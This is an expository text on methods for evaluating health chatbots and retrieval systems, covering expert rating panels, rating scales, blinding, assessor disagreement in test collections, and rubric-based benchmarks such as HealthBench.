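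If the raters disagree too much, the team revises the instructions, retrains the raters and repeats the scoring until agreement reaches a target such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. When nearly all answers are good, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on almost everything (the kappa paradox), so the team could keep retraining them needlessly.

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers what researchers should publish afterwards. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, first reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40 percent reported basics such as the date the researchers questioned the chatbot. After 531 people voted on possible items in two rounds, a panel of 48 settled on 12 items with 39 parts. Researchers who follow CHART identify the exact model and publish their prompts and the chatbot's full answers. They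 also define what counted as a correct answer, describe the raters, state whether the raters knew which system wrote each answer, explain the sample size and report any harmful answers.

Huo and colleagues stress that CHART guides reporting and can't be used to appraise a study's quality. A weak study can comply by describing its weaknesses. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) illustrates the items with an invented report in which a surgical resident and a patient rate the answers while knowing which chatbot wrote them. The report meets the item on blinding because it discloses that the raters knew.

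### Design choices and the reasons for them

A rating scale needs enough steps to separate the answers but few enough that raters can tell neighbouring steps apart. A yes-or-no scale gives an adequate answer and an excellent one the same score, while few raters could explain the difference between a 6 and a 7 on a ten-point scale. Scores for good systems also cluster near the top of a scale, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The chatbot that Guo and colleagues tested, for example, averaged 4.37 out of 5.

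Written anchors are descriptions of what each grade means. Without them, Yang and colleagues warn, raters tend to fall back on their own experience. Guo and colleagues labelled the two ends of their quality scales "very poor" and "excellent", but for safety they described every level, from no concern to advice that was unsafe or clearly contraindicated. Anchors for the completeness of an answer to the ibuprofen claim might look like this:

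| Grade | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves out something that could lead to harm | Suggests paracetamol first, with no warning about week 20 |
| 1 | Gives the safety warnings but leaves out other things the reader needs | Warns about week 20, with no alternative for pain |
| 2 | Gives the warnings and the other things the reader needs | Warns about week 20, explains why and suggests an alternative |

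Without the anchors, one expert might give the paracetamol answer a middle grade because it is true and helpful, and another might give it the lowest grade.

Raters should also score each quality separately, since a single overall grade hides what the rater was reacting to. Averaging the scales afterwards hides some of this again. Guo and colleagues averaged six qualities into an overall score, so an extra point for empathy made up for a lost point on clinical accuracy. They kept safety out of the average, however, and Li and colleagues likewise counted seven yes-or-no safety items separately. Separate scales can still be affected by what the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920 as a halo, where a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others. Asking about safety and accuracy before tone may help a little.

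Blinding means hiding from raters who or what wrote an answer, because they may favour or distrust a particular source. Tam and colleagues found that only 41 of their 142 studies reported blinding. Removing the label may not be enough. Guo and colleagues asked raters to guess the source of each answer, and the raters were right in 80.7 percent of 864 ratings. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, which probably made guessing easier. Asking raters to guess is worth copying because it shows whether the blinding worked. Two configurations of one assistant are easier to disguise, though a difference in how they format citations could still reveal which is which.

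Raters compare each answer with the one they have just read, so the order of answers matters. If configuration B's answer gives the week-20 warning and A's does not, the omission stands out to a rater who reads B first, but a rater who reads A first may miss it. Raters also get tired and change their standards as they go. Randomizing the order separately for each claim and rater spreads these effects evenly over both configurations.

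In a pilot round, raters try the scale on a few answers and compare results before the real test. Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital team that trains seven raters for two hours, has them score ten outputs and then rewrites the instructions. Guo and colleagues explained criteria while rating was under way, telling raters how to score guideline adherence when an answer cited no guideline, and how to score actionability when the question called for an explanation rather than an action. Both questions would probably have come up sooner in a pilot. The pilot answers should stay out of the final test because the raters have already discussed them.

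Raters should then score the answers alone before discussing them. Otherwise a senior colleague's opinion can sway the others, and the agreement coefficient will partly measure deference. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice*, clinicians independently scored five chatbots' answers to 61 questions, and the researchers analysed their agreement before any attempt at consensus. The panel in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* met beforehand to agree on what counted as safe and clinically useful, then scored the answers independently.

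Adjudication settles disagreements between raters, and the right method depends on the quality being rated. For clarity or empathy, an average is usually good enough. For safety, an average or a majority vote can discard the kind of observation experts are hired to make, because only one rater in three may notice a missing warning. In one analysis, Li and colleagues counted a failure only when both raters had marked it, which guards against false alarms but can miss real dangers. A cautious team would have the panel review every answer that any rater flagged, and would keep the original grades alongside the final one.

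### A blinded comparison in diabetes care

Guo and colleagues' study of continuous glucose monitors, wearable sensors that track blood sugar through the day, shows both what an expert panel can do and where it struggles. The researchers combined real glucose records with invented patient histories to make 12 cases. Six specialists each took two cases and answered 12 questions about each, as if writing to the patient. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could look up guidelines, answered the same 144 questions. Three specialists then rated each of the 288 answers on six qualities, and none rated their own.

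The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58, an estimated difference of 0.78 points (95 percent interval 0.69 to 0.87). The chatbot scored higher on all six qualities, with the largest difference on empathy (1.06) and the smallest on guideline adherence (0.50). Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each source.

However, the raters hardly agreed about individual answers. For overall quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the specialists' answers, so less than 5 percent of the variation in one rater's scores for the specialists came from real differences between their answers. Averaging three raters raised the two figures only to 0.354 and 0.125. The ICC for all the answers together was 0.272, higher than either single-rater figure, probably because it also reflects the gap between the two sources, which the raters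 tended to notice.

This may be good enough for choosing between the chatbot and the specialists, because individual errors partly cancel out over 432 ratings on each side, but it is much less useful for finding and fixing the chatbot's worst answers. That is a serious problem for the expert-panel view, which relies on experts to spot the rare dangerous answer. Agreement was also lowest on clinical accuracy, where the single-rater ICC for all the answers was 0.087, compared with 0.324 for empathy. Part of that difference may be because the chatbot and the specialists were further apart on empathy.

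Defenders of expert panels can reply that the answers were mostly decent, which lowers any ICC, and that better rater preparation improves agreement. Li and colleagues gave their raters a 21-item scoring guide and got a single-rater ICC of 0.57. The trained clinicians in Yu and colleagues' kidney disease study reached 0.647 for accuracy. Preparation probably explains some of the improvement, but both studies mixed systems or sources of unequal quality, which also raises the ICC.

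The gap of 0.78 also needs some care, because the raters usually knew which answers came from the chatbot and several of the specialists had co-authored the paper. Guo and colleagues had suggested answers of 150 to 250 words, but the specialists wrote about 75. The chatbot was therefore compared with brief replies written for a study, although adjusting for length didn't account for its lead. The size of such a gap can also depend heavily on who does the rating. In Li and colleagues' study, all four raters preferred the AI's consultations, but their average gaps ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points on a five-point scale.

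### Are the steps equal?

A more basic problem is that average scores treat every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose both raters give every document from configuration A a 1, and give half of B's documents a 0 and the other half a 2. Both configurations average 1.0. But the numbers are only labels for "not relevant", "partly relevant" and "relevant", and changing them can change which configuration scores higher even when the raters' judgments stay the same. Someone who thinks a relevant document is worth much more than a partly relevant one could reasonably use 0, 1 and 3, and then A averages 1.0 and B averages 1.5. Someone who thinks partly relevant documents are nearly as good as relevant ones might use 0, 2 and 3, and then A averages 2.0 and B averages 1.5.

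Researchers often treat ratings as ordinary numbers anyway. The most common statistical test in Tam and colleagues' review was the t-test, which compares averages. Guo and colleagues also treated their 1-to-5 ratings as continuous, then checked the result with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size. The result was the same, but ranking differences still requires deciding whether going from 1 to 2 is as big a step as going from 4 to 5. A sign test uses only the direction of each difference. Li and colleagues ran one on 115 pairs in which the same rater had scored both consultations for a case, and the AI scored higher in 107. However, each consultation's score was an average over many items, and averaging also assumes equal steps.

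The simplest reply is to publish how many times raters gave each grade. Suppose the team's 120 ratings broke down as follows:

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ratings of 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Ratings of 2 | 32 | 45 |
| Average with grades 0, 1, 2 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Average with grades 0, 1, 3 | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| Average with grades 0, 2, 3 | 2.20 | 2.58 |

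B has fewer zeros and more twos than A, so it leads however anyone spaces the grades. The counts therefore show that unequal steps between grades aren't the team's main worry here. When one assistant has fewer zeros but the other has more twos, as when A gets only ones and B gets zeros and twos, an average hides the choice between an assistant that is always partly helpful and one that is either very good or useless.

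A team that wants a single figure can fit an ordinal model, also called a cumulative model. Peter McCullagh set out the standard version in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (1980). It assumes that a rater forms a continuous impression of each document and gives a higher grade each time the impression passes a threshold. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so nobody has to assume that they are evenly spaced:

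log( P(grade ≤ k) / P(grade > k) ) = θₖ − β

Here θₖ is the threshold above grade k, and β is zero for configuration A and measures how far ratings shift upward for B. In the table, the odds of a 2 are 32 to 28 for A and 45 to 15 for B, or 2.6 times as high for B. The odds of at least a 1 are 50 to 10 for A and 55 to 5 for B, or 2.2 times as high for B. The model assumes that one ratio fits both comparisons, and the best estimate of that ratio is about 2.6. The model can also include terms for strict raters and difficult claims.

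When A gets only ones, A always does better at reaching at least a 1, and B always does better at reaching a 2. No single β in the model can describe that difference, so the team has to decide which kind of assistant it would rather give to patients.

The remaining reply is to drop the scale and ask for a preference. An expert sees both configurations' answers to the same claim, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the one a patient should receive. This avoids the problem of how to space the steps on a scale, and a strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice. Preferences can also separate two strong systems that would both score near the top of a five-point scale. But the number of pairs per claim rises from one with two configurations to ten with five. A preference alone also doesn't show whether the expert was responding to accuracy, length or tone, or whether either answer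 is good enough. If both answers leave out the week-20 warning, the expert can still prefer one of them, so the team has to ask separately whether each answer is safe to send.

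## The case for many questions with few ratings each

Researchers who evaluate search engines would instead have the team assign one person to grade the documents for each claim and use the time saved to cover more claims. Findings going back to the 1960s show that people disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant, but that their disagreement rarely changes which search system ranks higher. They reason that a second opinion on the same documents is therefore less useful than a first opinion on a new claim.

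Some simple arithmetic points the same way. The gap between configurations A and B varies from claim to claim. Call that variance C, and call R the extra variance that one rater's errors add to the gap on each claim. If k raters grade each of n claims, the variance of the average gap is

(C + R/k) / n

The team's design, with two raters on each of ten claims, gives (C + R/2)/10. Putting one rater on each of twenty claims also uses 120 ratings and gives (C + R)/20. The second figure is smaller whenever the gap varies between claims, and a third smaller if C and R are equal. The formula assumes that raters' errors do not depend on which configuration fetched the document, and most doubts about this view concern that assumption.

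### How a test collection works

*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes a test collection as a set of documents, a set of questions, and judgments of which documents are relevant to which questions. A researcher runs every question through a search system, looks up the judgments for the documents it returns, and computes a score. Researchers use the scores to compare rival systems or configurations of one system.

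In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon built the test collection that became the model for later ones, at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England. The collection had 1,400 short records of aeronautics papers and 221 questions written by researchers in the field, and Cleverdon's students checked every record against every question. Nobody can do that with millions of documents, so the organisers of TREC, a yearly series of search contests run by the US standards institute NIST, use pooling. Each competing system submits its top documents for a question, the organisers merge the lists into a pool, and an assessor grades it. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, which can penalise a later system that finds relevant documents nobody graded.

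A common score for graded judgments is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when a system ranks the best documents first. It is calculated by dividing each document's grade by log₂(position + 1), summing the results, and dividing that total by the highest total any ordering could reach. Suppose configuration A fetches three documents for the ibuprofen claim, graded 2, 0 and 1. Its total is 2/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 2.5. If the three best documents in the pool have grades of 2, 2 and 1, the highest possible total is 2 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 3.76, and A scores 2.5/3.76 = 0.66. The researcher then averages the scores over all the questions.

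### Different judges, similar rankings

One of the first attempts to compare two retrieval systems failed because the judges disagreed. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes how two organisations in the 1950s each searched 15,000 documents for 98 requests and judged the results separately. Even after discussing their differences, they agreed on only 30.9 percent of the relevant documents, and the test went no further. Builders of later collections mostly avoided the problem by using one judge per question, which left open whether a different judge would have changed the results.

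In *Relevance Assessments and Retrieval System Evaluation*, Lesk and Salton (1969) tested whether using different people's relevance judgments changes how search techniques rank. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library and information science. Each person judged the abstracts for their own queries and then for six queries written by someone else. The two sets of judgments agreed on about 30 percent of the relevant documents. Lesk and Salton then scored three search techniques four times, using the query writers' judgments, the second judges' judgments, only the documents both had accepted, and all the documents either had accepted. The techniques ranked in the same order every time.

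Other researchers repeated the test in other fields. For *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (1970), Cleverdon obtained three new sets of judgments for the aeronautics collection and ranked nineteen indexing methods again. The correlation between the new and original rankings never fell below 0.921. Robert Burgin ran a medical version in 1992, with 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis, 100 queries and four groups of judges, from research specialists to a medical bibliographer. The groups agreed on 40 percent of relevant documents. According to Saracevic, Burgin found that average retrieval performance did not differ noticeably across the four sets of judgments, but that there were many differences on individual queries.

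The best-known study is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), by Ellen Voorhees of NIST. It used questions from the fourth TREC contest. The assessor who wrote each question had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors then independently judged up to 200 of the documents that the first had marked relevant and 200 that the first had rejected. All three marked as relevant only 30 percent of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant.

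Voorhees used the three opinions to build alternative sets of judgments. Choosing one of the three assessors for each of 48 questions gives 3⁴⁸ possible sets, or about 80 billion trillion. NIST could have ended up with any of them if it had assigned its assessors differently. Voorhees drew 100,000 of these sets at random, ranked 33 search systems by each one, and compared the rankings.

She measured Kendall's tau and the swap probability. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. Thirty-three systems form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order about 29 pairs differently. The swap probability is the share of sets that reverse the more common order of two systems. If system X beats system Y under 97,000 of the 100,000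 sets, the pair has a swap probability of 0.03. The highest possible value is 0.5, which means that each system wins equally often and the choice of assessor decides the winner.

Tau was high, and swaps were rare. Voorhees got the same result from a second test of 74 systems on fifty questions, for which assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents. But the absolute scores changed with the assessor, so in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees treats only comparisons within one collection as meaningful. For the team, this means that only the gap between the averages of 1.37 and 1.67 is worth interpreting.

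### The 2025 re-annotation

Voorhees's systems searched long news articles, and the assessors worked from detailed descriptions of what each question meant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the finding still holds for a collection more like the ones developers use now, the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection. It has 43 questions that people typed into Bing, and its documents are short web passages. Eight retrieval researchers regraded the passages on the original four-step scale, with two researchers per question.

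| | Voorhees | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | News articles | Short web passages |
| Description of each question | Detailed | None |
| Grades | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap between judges | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Rank correlation (tau) | 0.890 | 0.897 |

The drop in overlap from 0.36 to 0.15 comes largely from the longer scale, because four grades give two people more ways to differ. When Parry and colleagues merged the grades into two, the original and new judges overlapped by 0.45 to 0.48. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the questions. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one researcher imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and the other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between them. The second researcher rejected nearly every passage.

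Although the overall ranking was stable, some systems moved a lot. Keyword-based systems mostly kept their places. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly in rank, and some pairs of a language-model system and a smaller neural system often swapped places despite a large difference in score. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their models, directly or by copying earlier models, to the preferences of the people who graded the collection in 2019. The evidence for this is mixed. One small model trained on a language model's rankings often rose under the new judgments, and the GPT-4o systems were steadier when a better search program supplied the first list. Many health assistants use language models to choose passages, and the old finding of stable rankings is weakest for that kind of system.

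Parry and colleagues also ranked the passages by the new judges' grades and scored that ranking against the 2019 judgments, as they would for a search system. The new judges scored about 0.81 on nDCG over the top ten results, and the best systems had reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably be matching the 2019 judges' opinions instead of finding better passages, though this is only a rough ceiling because the human score has an uncertainty of about 0.05 either way. Similarly, a team that tunes its assistant for months against the same two raters' grades could end up matching those raters' opinions instead of improving its answers.

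### Why disagreement can cancel

According to *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016), Lesk and Salton gave two reasons for their result. The scores were averages over many queries, and judges disagreed mostly about borderline documents. Averaging helps if a rater grades some documents too high and others too low, regardless of which system retrieved them, because the error in the average score then shrinks as the number of questions grows.

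Leniency can cancel even without a large number of questions. Suppose a grade is the document's quality plus the rater's leniency plus a random error. When one rater grades both configurations, the difference is

(quality of B + leniency + error) − (quality of A + leniency + error) = quality of B − quality of A + random error

Suppose A and B are equally good and a typical rater would give each an average rating of 1.4, but rater 2 is more lenient than rater 1 by 0.2. If the same rater scores both A and B, that rater's leniency affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

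| Assignment | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: both raters grade everything | A 1.4, B 1.4 | A 1.6, B 1.6 | 0 |
| Divided by claim: each rater grades A and B on half the claims | A 1.4, B 1.4 | A 1.6, B 1.6 | 0 |
| Split: each rater grades one configuration | A 1.4 | B 1.6 | 0.2 |

In the split assignment, the whole 0.2 enters the result, so the team's measured gap of 0.30 could consist of a real difference of 0.10 and 0.20 of leniency. Testing more claims would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Search researchers recommend the design in the middle row, where each claim has one rater who sees both configurations. Their advice to use few ratings is sound only under this condition.

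In the running example, rater 1 averages 1.50 and rater 2 averages 1.53, so a split assignment might have biased the comparison only slightly. But the team couldn't have known that without having both raters grade some of the same documents. If crossing is impossible, a team can spread each configuration over many raters. If raters' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, five raters per configuration leave a standard error of about 0.2 × √(2/5) = 0.13 in the gap, which is still large compared with a gap of 0.30.

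Leniency also cancels less completely on a three-step scale than in the formula, because grades can't go above 2. The 60 ratings of A's documents included 18 grades of 1, and the 60 ratings of B's included 10. A lenient rater who turned every 1 into a 2 would reduce the gap from 0.30 to 0.17, and a strict rater who turned every 1 into a 0 would increase it to 0.43. B leads either way, which matches Voorhees's finding that the choice of assessor affects the size of a difference but usually not its direction.

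Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, measured how consistent assessors are with themselves by finding near-identical documents in TREC collections that they had judged more than once for the same question. Among pairs in which at least one document was judged relevant, 15 to 24 percent got two different grades. The pairs with different grades tended to be further apart in the judging order, and assessors also tended to repeat the grade they had just given. A crossed design therefore still needs the random ordering that expert panels use, with both configurations' documents shuffled together within each claim. A document that both configurations fetched should appear once and get one grade that counts for both.

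### How far the finding carries to health assistants

Search contests compare dozens of systems, some good and some poor, and a high tau mostly reflects how easy it is to tell the good from the poor. The few pairs that swap places in the ranking tend to be close in quality. Two configurations of one assistant that differ only in the search query are likely to be a close pair, so a tau of 0.9 among 33 systems is weak evidence that the order of those two would hold.

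The team can work out how much its choice of rater matters. Voorhees's method would use one of the two raters' grades for each claim, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of judgments. B leads by 18 points when both raters' grades count, so it leads by an average of 9 points across these sets. The raters' grades differ by a total of 20 points over the 60 documents, so switching between raters can move the lead by at most 10 points from that average. A would therefore lead by at most one point in any set. With a gap this large, the search researchers are right that the choice of rater hardly matters, and the team should worry more about its choice of ten claims. But if B had led by only 6 points with both raters' grades counted, or 0.10 on the 0-to-2 scale, the result could range from A leading by 7 points to B leading by 13.

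Small tests have produced reversals. Saracevic describes a 1996 study by Peter Wallis and James Thom that compared two retrieval techniques on seven queries, about the size of the team's test. The techniques did not rank in the same order under all three sets of judgments, though their scores were close each time. In 2001 Voorhees found another exception, using fifty questions. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. This matters for an assistant that fetches only three documents per claim, since its answer may depend on whether one of them is excellent.

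Palotti and colleagues tested the finding on health searches. Their 66 queries came from lay people who typed searches after seeing pictures or videos of symptoms, such as "dry red and scaly feet in children" for ringworm. Paid medical students graded web pages from 0 to 2, and these grades were used to rank 42 sets of search results. Swapping one paid student's grades for another's gave a tau of 0.90 to 0.96 between the rankings. This result is weaker support than it seems, because only 13 queries had two paid raters and most of the grades stayed the same.

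For 44 of the queries, Palotti and colleagues also collected new grades from unpaid medical students and from lay people. Tau fell to between 0.64 and 0.81 for the students, depending on the score, and to between 0.67 and 0.75 for the lay people. On the score where the students reached 0.64, randomly assigned grades reached 0.60. The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, whereas the paid students had to judge whether it supported the correct diagnosis. That difference favours search systems that match words, so adding queries doesn't remove it.

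Lay raters did better at judging whether a patient could understand the page. Tau stayed between 0.82 and 0.90 whoever made these judgments, and Palotti and colleagues suggest leaving them to cheaper raters. Some of that stability arises because the score also included relevance grades. Query wording mattered too. When Palotti and colleagues kept only one of the three wordings they had for most symptoms, tau against the full ranking was between 0.60 and 0.82. A team that adds claims could therefore include several ways of asking about ibuprofen in pregnancy as well as new topics.

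Raters of health answers can easily share a preference for one style or type of source. Suppose both raters find patient leaflets easier to read than study abstracts and grade them 0.5 too high for relevance. If leaflets make up 20 percent of the documents A fetches and 60 percent of those B fetches, B gains 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.20 over A without being any better. A crossed design doesn't remove this error, because it depends on the document and not on the rater. Rating more claims doesn't remove it either. Because the raters share the preference, they tend to agree, so kappa can be high despite the error. The same can happen with whole answers if raters favour longer or warmer ones.

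A team can look for such a preference by calculating the gap separately for leaflets and for abstracts. If B leads within both types, the preference can't explain the whole gap. If B leads only because it fetches more leaflets, the team has to decide whether leaflets deserve their higher grades. Adding a rater with a different background, such as a patient alongside two clinicians, may help.

Three clinicians will find more missing warnings in the same number of hours if they grade different answers than if they all grade the same ones. Suppose one answer in ten lacks a warning, and only one clinician in three would notice. If all three independently grade the same ten answers, those answers contain one missing warning on average, and at least one clinician catches it 70 percent of the time. If they instead grade ten different answers each, the 30 answers contain three missing warnings on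 average, and the clinicians catch one of them. A panel is still better for a clinic that has to check a fixed set of answers before patients see them, because a single rater overlooks a missing warning 67 percent of the time, while all three panel members overlook it only 30 percent of the time.

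## The case for small yes-or-no judgments

A clinician rating an answer about ibuprofen in pregnancy can overlook a missing warning about use from week 20 because the instructions don't mention it. If the instructions include the question "Does the answer tell the reader to avoid ibuprofen from about week 20?", almost any careful reader will notice the omission. Some evaluators therefore favor having an expert write such narrow questions in advance and having raters answer each one yes or no.

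One argument for small yes-or-no judgments is that a broad grade mixes several questions. Scoring each quality separately helps, but even a relevance grade can mix several. For a trial of ibuprofen for pain just after childbirth, the team could replace the grade with three questions: whether the participants were pregnant, whether they took ibuprofen or a closely related drug, and whether the study reports effects on mother or baby. Both raters would probably answer no, yes and yes. The team still has to decide whether those answers make the document relevant, but it can do so once, before the rating starts.

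Narrow judgments are also easier to act on. A developer can do little with an average of 3.6 out of 5, but can look for the cause if four answers in ten omit the same warning.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI built HealthBench around small yes-or-no judgments, with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians. The model under test writes the next reply, and a second model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not met. TechRound counts 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for something the reply should not contain. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness and 33 percent concern accuracy.

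The score for one reply is:

score = (points for criteria met, minus penalties) / (total positive points available)

Suppose an assistant replies to the ibuprofen claim: "No. Avoid ibuprofen from about week 20, because it can harm the baby's kidneys. Before that you can take it freely." A hypothetical rubric with three criteria might mark this reply as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts |
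|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen from about week 20 | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +4 | No | 0 |
| Says that ibuprofen needs no medical advice before week 20 | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The reply earns 5 of 12 possible points, or 0.42. A reply that met only the last criterion would score −0.25. The final score is the average over all conversations, and an average below zero is set to zero.

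OpenAI checked its original grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who had marked the same replies. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met", each calculated with the per-grade formula described earlier. Macro F1 is useful here because physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria "met", so a grader that marked everything "met" would match 77 percent of their judgments but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

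Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against the colleagues who had judged the same reply and got 0.672, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached 0.698. Models therefore seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. However, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, checked graders on 52 of the original English conversations and found scores of 0.667 to 0.674, against 0.728 for the physicians.

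This check covers only 34 general criteria on which physicians had agreed, so it is weak evidence about the thousands written for single conversations. Raters also often disagree on yes-or-no marks. Two physicians marking 911 criteria for *JHealthBench-L* agreed on 75.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.51.

Changing the grader can also shift the scores. The *MeditronFO* team's grader scored one model 6.4 points lower on the general criteria than OpenAI's grader had. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, Inspect Evals recorded 0.505 for OpenAI's o3 model on 250 conversations, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's full test. As with test collections, only scores produced under the same conditions are comparable.

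OpenAI extended the method in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors had tried to expose the models' weaknesses in about a third of the examples. Doctors who wrote replies with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 in a workspace built for clinicians scored 59.0. The doctors' low score suggests that the rubrics list more than a competent doctor would normally write, so it is not a pass mark. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran eight models on both tests and dropped the original HealthBench because the models' scores on it barely differed.

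OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026, and that their comments were becoming new criteria. OpenAI still uses broad ratings. A separate panel compared physicians' and models' replies on qualities such as accuracy and communication, across 3,500 responses.

### Rating one sentence at a time

HealthBench's physicians narrowed the rating question, but evaluators can also keep the question the same and have raters grade one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with grading whole answers. The study used 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, each paired with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Three physicians rated each answer, drawn from a group of six hired through a freelancing site.

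The physicians judged correctness, relevance and whether the text communicated risks, all on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". For sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. They alternated between blocks of whole-answer and sentence ratings.

Bologna and colleagues then merged the five grades into three, because distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" mostly added noise. They also converted the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect and passed on relevance if any sentence was relevant. The sentence column below gives both the five-grade and three-grade results, and all the figures are Randolph's kappa.

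| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Correctness is easier to judge one sentence at a time because a rater can check a single factual statement without weighing it against the rest of the answer. Part of the gain in agreement may come from the measure, though, because the physicians found nearly every sentence correct and Randolph's kappa does not discount agreement that arises when one grade is so common.

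A sentence's relevance depends on the question and on the rest of the answer. One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. GPT-4's answer explained that the drug reduces the oil that skin glands release. One physician could call that sentence relevant because it shows how the drug differs from an antibiotic, and another could call it a digression from the question about the baby. The whole answer covers both questions, so physicians have less to disagree about when they rate it as a whole. The study's definition of relevance also includes addressing all the patient's concerns, which a single sentence can rarely do.

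Raters agreed poorly about risks whether they judged whole answers or single sentences, probably because they had to think of warnings that were not in the text. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists, and a criterion such as "warns about week 20" would be one item on such a list. Their experiment supports rating facts sentence by sentence, but it did not test narrow questions like HealthBench's.

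Sentence ratings also changed which source looked best. On whole answers, the physicians' replies averaged 0.78 for correctness, GPT-4's 0.92 and Llama's 0.93. Sentence by sentence, the averages were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93. The physicians had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality when grading whole answers. If so, those grades mixed two questions, which supports the case for narrow judgments. But the physicians' lower grades may also have reflected real omissions, which a rater cannot mark down when looking at one sentence.

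Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. Bologna and colleagues propose having physicians rate only three sentences, which takes about as long as rating the whole answer. Ratings from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings from all six, but because the three are among the six, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated.

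Rating a random sample of each answer's sentences works well for estimating an assistant's average accuracy over many answers, but it is a poor way to find dangerous answers. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a rater who sees three sentences at random has only a 38 percent chance of seeing the error.

### Rubrics for single cases

Raters have to grade again whenever developers change an assistant, but developers can reuse a written rubric for every later version. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* with Hyperscribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study.

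Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, with a median of five criteria per rubric. For each case, a clinician read the transcript, compared three to five drafts and picked the best and the worst before writing the criteria. A model then scored the best and worst drafts three times each against the rubric, giving anything from 0 to full credit on each criterion. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score beat the worst draft's highest. About half of the rubrics passed. The median gap between best and worst was 83 points out of 100, but the acceptance rule had already removed every rubric that scored the worst draft above the best.

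The rubric scores did change as the product changed. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 percent across seven versions, and the increase came when the developers switched to newer language models.

The two clinicians' rubrics for a case often ranked its ten drafts differently. The median Kendall's tau between them was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three, when most drafts were near the top of the scale. At a tau of 0.40, two rubrics order 13 or 14 of the 45 pairs of drafts differently. The ranking for any one case therefore depends heavily on which clinician wrote the rubric. Averaging over many cases should cancel some of this effect, as it does for search systems, unless the clinicians share the same preferences.

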